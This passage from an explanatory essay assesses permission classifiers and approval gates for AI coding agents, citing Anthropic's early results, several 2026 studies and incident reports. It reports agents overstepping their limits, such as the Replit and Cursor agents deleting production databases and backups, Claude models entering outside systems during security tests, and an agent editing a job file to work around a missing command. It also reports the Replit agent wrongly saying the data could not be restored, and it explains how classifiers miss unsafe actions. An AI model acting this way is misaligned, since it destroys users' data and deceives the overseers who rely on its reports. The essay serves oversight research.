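In Anthropic's first results, which came from its own employees' use, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and let through 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

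In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a manager who says "sort out the furniture" hasn't agreed to spend 60,000 euros. This is a good reason to use a fixed spending limit where one is available.

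*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests, most of them vague about their exact target. One request asked the agent to cancel "stale jobs" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. Automatic mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%). Ji and colleagues stress that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

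In the study, 36.8% of state-changing actions were edits to files in the project folder, which automatic mode allows without review by the classifier. When the command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead, which was the easiest option available and required no deception. Exempting these edits violates Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked, although the damage depends on what the folder contains. An edit to source code is easy to reverse, but an edit to live records may not be. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

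Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested automatic mode on two benchmarks. The second hid harmful code inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run, so the wording of the commands didn't reveal it. The researchers then replaced the classifier with a checker that, like Tether, first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judged what it did.

| Share of tasks that ended in harm | First benchmark | Hidden harmful code |
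|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Automatic mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Automatic mode's classifier replaced by the new checker | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The agent and both checkers ran on models from other companies, so these results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product. The last two rows are a fair comparison because the models were the same. The new checker did better because it had better evidence, not because it was stricter, since it blocked 2.0% of harmless tasks that used the same commands, compared with 3.9% for automatic mode.

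### Two deleted databases

Statistics like these seldom explain how a particular failure happened. Case reports can, especially when the people involved have described it themselves.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which no changes are allowed, and the agent's instructions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the production database, which held the live data, without asking. SFist (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts about the deletion and a reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed it and called it unacceptable.

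According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin then recovered it manually. This is a reason to distrust the agent's other statements about the incident, including the often-quoted claim that it had "panicked", because a language model can produce a convincing but false explanation of its behaviour.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which turns the instruction into a hard constraint outside the agent. In a post that NDTV reproduces, Masad said the change would "prevent this categorically". The company also improved its system for restoring data and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

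The separation has to cover everything the agent can use, including its passwords. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists a similar case from April 2026. A coding agent in Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test environment for PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. The agent used an access token with broad permissions to delete PocketOS's production database and backups. The hosting company, Railway, later helped recover the data. Under Besanson's rule on authority, the deletion would have needed permission from everyone in the chain, and a token limited to the test environment would have enforced that requirement.

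*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in instruction files for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that the program's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and a comparison with human labels suggested that this estimate was too high. A permission rule can block a named command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect file contents. Hong and colleagues found a much higher share, 74%, for three sets of precise rules, partly because they counted any rule that purpose-written code could check.

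A restriction that sounds technical may be stated but not enforced. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' real systems during security tests, because the tests' designers had assumed the models had no internet access but hadn't blocked it.

### Why prevented harms rarely appear

A case report can prove that a failure is possible, and it often identifies the missing control. The two database cases are strong evidence against relying on an instruction or a task's intended scope. They don't show how often agents delete databases, because nobody knows how many agents had similar access and did no damage. They also can't show that the remedies work, because reports could stop for many reasons.

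The records contain errors. The OECD's AI incident entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. Part of the entry is AI-generated. A researcher who used such entries to count permanent data losses would get the wrong total.

Some harms go unrecorded because nobody notices them. Anthropic found the first three of its security-test incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, months after at least one of them happened. That search missed a fourth incident, which was discovered only when staff gathered more transcripts for an outside investigator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Few companies keep such records or could afford to search them.

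Prevented harms are even harder to find. When a checker blocks a database deletion, no data is lost, so there is no damage to report. Anthropic's announcement is unusual in describing three such cases from its own offices. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. Nobody can be sure how much damage would have followed, and a company promoting a checker has good reason to choose its best examples.

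The number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many dangerous actions a classifier stopped, because some blocks are false alarms. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts contained at least one block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, as in Anthropic's early test, false alarms alone would produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions with 26 calls. Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

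Harms that people prevent leave even less trace. When a manager refuses an order for 60,000 euros' worth of chairs, the log contains the refusal and perhaps a short reason. Because the order never went through, nobody will find out whether it was wasteful or the manager misread it.
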